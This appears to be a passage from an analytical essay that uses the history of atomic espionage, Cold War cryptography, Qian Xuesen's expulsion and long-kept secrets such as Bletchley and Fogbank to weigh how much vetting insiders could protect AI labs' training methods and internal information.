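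Some of what Fuchs knew soon went out of date. He attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb in April 1946 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990), but American physicists came up with a very different design in 1951.

Vetting exposed neither Fuchs nor Hall. MI5 investigated Fuchs again after the war and let him keep working at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. The first real lead to him came in 1949, when American codebreakers decoded old Soviet cables and found one of his reports, according to The New York Review of Books. The cables also led the FBI to Hall, but prosecutors never charged him. Russell McNutt, an engineer at a contractor, gave the Soviets the design of a uranium plant, and the FBI never suspected him, according to the journalist Sarah Pruitt.

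### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme are between six months and two years. Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved it months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Georgy Flerov, a leading Soviet nuclear physicist, said one or two years at most in an interview that appears in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs. A CIA reviewer called the 1949 Soviet test "the direct result" of spying, which is compatible with these estimates because even a six-month delay would have pushed the test into 1950.

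The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American lead was just over 49 months. On these estimates, it would have been about 55 to 73 months without spies, or 12% to 49% longer. The top of that range is close to the 50% gain from removing every disloyal insider in Case B of the model. Real vetting would have extended the lead by less, because it would have missed some spies.

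Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a number on the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme, because the Soviets didn't fully trust the stolen material and repeated all the work. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, also had to hide the source of the material, so many of his colleagues thought that another Soviet group had done the work or that he had wonderful intuition. According to Holloway, they then had to redo the calculations themselves. But Kurchatov, who had seen more of the material than almost anyone, wrote at the time that espionage had let the programme bypass many laborious stages.

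The witnesses also had reputations to defend. History Today reports that when former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb in the 1990s, angry scientists published records of their own achievements.

A shortage of uranium probably delayed the Soviet bomb more than a lack of physics knowledge did. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium supply. In 1945 a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first reactor. Some estimates say that all the spies together saved no more time than that. If the plutonium wasn't going to be ready until 1949 anyway, having the bomb's design early may not have brought the test forward by much.

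This may be a poor guide to AI, because a more efficient training method can partly make up for missing chips, whereas a bomb design can't make up for missing plutonium. A foreign developer short of chips might therefore gain more from a theft than Kurchatov did.

### What the Soviets learned without spies

By 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, had calculated that a uranium bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material. They worked from a paper that Peierls had published after wondering whether to publish it. In Britain in 1940, Peierls and Otto Frisch had used the same paper to reach a similar conclusion in secret. The German invasion stopped the Soviet work, but Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without intelligence from spies, though more slowly.

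Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the scientists in the United States who discovered plutonium withheld the details from publication until after the war. But in 1942 Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and concluded that someone was working on a bomb.

A stolen secret could also go unused at first. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and by October a spy had got its report to Moscow. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov didn't see the report until about a year later.

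In August 1945, days after the bombings of Japan, the US government published an official history, the Smyth Report. It explained how fission could make a weapon, the principle of a gun-type bomb and, in general terms, how American plants produced uranium-235 and plutonium. Henry Smyth left out implosion, which Fuchs supplied to the Soviet Union. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie mentions an account that a high-school physics teacher had used the Smyth Report to calculate the size of a bomb. Soviet scientists learned from the Smyth Report that both materials worked, which gave them the confidence to concentrate on plutonium first.

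The Soviets learned more from Hiroshima than from any document, and two weeks later Stalin made the bomb his state's highest priority. Many American scientists argued in the late 1940s that the only real secret had been whether a bomb would work. Groves and other well-informed generals thought that a rival would still have to reinvent a great many industrial techniques, and that secrecy was worthwhile if it slowed the rival down and made the work more expensive. Wellerstein sees some merit in both arguments. The four-year gap between the first American and Soviet bombs also fits both, because Hiroshima prompted Stalin to prioritise the bomb, but the Soviets still needed time to work out the missing techniques.

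Groves greatly overestimated how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. He told Congress in 1945 that another country might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, whereas the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed five in 1946. Gordin found that people with more access to the secrets tended to expect the monopoly to last longer. Managers at an AI lab could easily make the same mistake about their own methods, though OpenAI reportedly made the opposite one, assuming that its rivals already knew about reasoning training.

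### Skills that the drawings left out

The Soviets took four years to copy a bomb even though they had a detailed description of it. In a 1995 study, reprinted in MacKenzie's book, MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued that this was because weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together.

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers said that a new colleague took five years to become useful. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. Even with computer programs of up to a million lines, designers thought a prediction was "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25% of it.

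The history of other bomb programmes points the same way:

- **Britain** had more than 20 scientists at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Copying the bomb still took five years, longer than the original project. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't attack.
- **Livermore**, the second American weapons laboratory, had full access to Los Alamos documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that the first left the bomb's tower standing. This was partly its own choice, because it was trying a new design.
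- **Pakistan** reportedly received a proven design from China and took several years to master it.
- **Iraq** bought furnaces, presses and design software abroad, but had no bomb by 1991, after about 15 years of work. Inspectors blamed a lack of skilled staff, though Israel had also bombed its reactor.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede several weaknesses in their case. Most of the designers wanted to go on testing bombs, so they had a reason to stress the limits of written knowledge. Most programmes also had to make their own uranium or plutonium, and nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the move faster than it had.

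An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s is further evidence against them. Three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from unclassified sources in about three years, as Nautilus describes in *How three students designed an atomic bomb*. But they never had to build the bomb, and most of the programmes ran into trouble at that stage.

Stolen files are probably more useful in AI than they were in weapons work. A training pipeline is code, so a thief can copy it exactly and run it without a skilled machinist. Engineers at a rival lab use similar tools and have read the same papers, so they can fill many of the gaps. They would still lack the judgement of the people who wrote the code, for example about when to stop a run that is going wrong.

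A researcher who changes jobs does bring that judgement, but only about their own part of the work. The British had 20 such people and still had large gaps in their knowledge.

### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps secret another key that decrypts it.

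James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was the first to think of public-key cryptography. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces his idea to a wartime Bell Labs proposal for securing phone calls. The receiver would add noise to the line, so that an eavesdropper heard only the noise, and then subtract it. Ellis showed in 1970 that something similar was possible for written messages, but he had no practical way to do it.

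His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, using the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Malcolm Williamson then devised a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. A textbook on the O'Reilly site dates Williamson's internal reports to 1974 and 1976.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford knew nothing of this work when they published the idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found essentially the same system as Cocks, and it became known as RSA. GCHQ said nothing publicly about its own work until 1997. Diffie accepts that this was a case of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

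| Insight | Secret discovery | Open discovery | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key idea | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Between 6 and 7 years |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Key agreement | Williamson, 1974, with the full report in 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 to 3 years from the idea, a few months from the report |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years |

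GCHQ concealed for 27 years that it had invented public-key cryptography first, but its longest lead over outsiders on any of the methods was less than seven years. As far as anyone knows, none of its staff leaked the methods. Outsiders rediscovered them independently, so better vetting wouldn't have lengthened the lead. GCHQ also seems to have made little use of the methods while it had them to itself.

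### Sixteen years ahead of the universities

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking a cipher. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Some differences in the output turn up more often than they would by chance, and these help the attacker narrow down the key.

IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, by 1974 while designing DES, a cipher that became the US government's standard. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, already knew about the attack and asked IBM to keep it quiet. IBM made DES resistant to it without explaining how it had chosen the design. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery and the secrecy in 1994.

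This is much better evidence for secrecy than GCHQ's experience, but the 16-year lead was over university researchers. The public record doesn't show whether or when Soviet codebreakers learned of the attack. The NSA's lead over IBM had ended by 1974, when IBM discovered the same attack while trying to build a strong cipher.

The lead was long partly because very few people outside governments and a few companies studied ciphers in the 1970s. Outsiders also saw nothing in DES to suggest that there was an unknown attack to look for, whereas sharing keys with a stranger was an obvious problem that Diffie was determined to solve. An AI method may likewise stay secret longer if nothing in the lab's products points to it and nobody else has noticed the problem it solves.

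In late 2026 AI companies privately told the US government that they had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since paused such research at the government's request, and that some officials fear China could steal it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports caution in disclosing such findings but opposes slowing the research. It argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) also argues that telling the labs to stop won't work.

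GCHQ's experience supports Goldwasser on whether a discovery will stay secret for good. But a weakness in encryption needs to stay secret only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems, which might take just a few years for many of them. A disloyal insider who revealed the weakness in the first month could do enormous damage, so vetting the people who know about it makes sense even if other countries will eventually find it.

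### The engineer who went to China

Vetting can also push know-how abroad. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer who came to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on secret projects during the Second World War. In 1945 the military sent him to Germany to question rocket scientists. The government withdrew his clearance in 1950 over an allegation, which he denied, that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s.

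Qian could not continue his work, so he tried to leave for China. US officials detained him, restricted his movements for five years and let him go in 1955, during talks over American prisoners in China. He later led China's missile programme. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had known him, later said that forcing him out was the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

The US government never publicly proved that Qian was a spy. Five years away from secret work must have made some of his knowledge stale, but he could still organise a large research programme and train others. China also had Soviet missiles to copy, so we can't tell how much of its progress was due to him. He might eventually have returned to China even if he had kept his clearance.

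The cases of Fuchs and Qian show that stricter rules have drawbacks as well as benefits. The warning sign in both cases was a past link to Communism, real for Fuchs and disputed for Qian. A rule that excluded everyone with such links would have kept out Fuchs, but it might also have kept out Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. He had Communist friends and relatives, and Groves overruled security officers to clear him in 1943.

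### Secrets that lasted for decades

Some secrets did last. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read German military codes, but Germany never realised during the war how much Britain was reading. The British public didn't hear the full story until 1974. Khariton ran the Soviet bomb laboratory from 1946, and Holloway doubts that outsiders knew this before the 1980s. Many of Khariton's scientists learned only around the end of the Soviet Union that their first bomb was a copy. The US government still hasn't said what Fogbank, a material in some of its nuclear warheads, is made of.

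Keeping a secret from the public for a long time doesn't always keep it from an adversary. John Cairncross, a spy at Bletchley, gave the Soviet Union decoded German messages. Williams's *The Fuchs Case* describes how American officials hid the codebreaking that exposed Fuchs. They didn't confirm it publicly until 1995, but Soviet agents inside American and British intelligence had told Moscow about it by about 1949. The United States has never officially disclosed exactly how its hydrogen bomb works, yet the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all built their own.

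The secrets that held best were mostly facts about what particular people had done, such as that Bletchley was reading German messages or who ran the Soviet laboratory. Outsiders could not have discovered these facts by experiment or worked them out from first principles. Fogbank is different, because another country could in principle invent it, but few have any reason to make that exact material. None of these secrets was in a product that outsiders could buy and study, and no competitor was offering to double the pay of the people who knew them.

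Keeping a secret that tightly risks losing the knowledge. When the United States needed more Fogbank in the 2000s, it had kept few records of how to make the material, and most of the people who knew had left. Engineers spent years relearning how to make it.

Most AI training methods are closer to public-key cryptography than to Bletchley. They work for anyone who finds them, thousands of researchers are looking, and labs sell the resulting models. The closest match to Bletchley is a lab's information about itself, such as its plans for the next model, the weak points in its defences and its list of failed experiments. A competitor can't rediscover a lab's plans, and would have to pay to repeat the failed experiments. Disloyal insiders probably account for a larger share of the risk to this information than to a simple method, so vetting should protect it better.

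Governments also controlled the job market in a way that AI labs can't. An American bomb designer who resigned from Los Alamos in the 1950s could lawfully do the same work almost nowhere except Livermore, which also required a clearance. A researcher who resigns from OpenAI can choose between several frontier labs in the same city.
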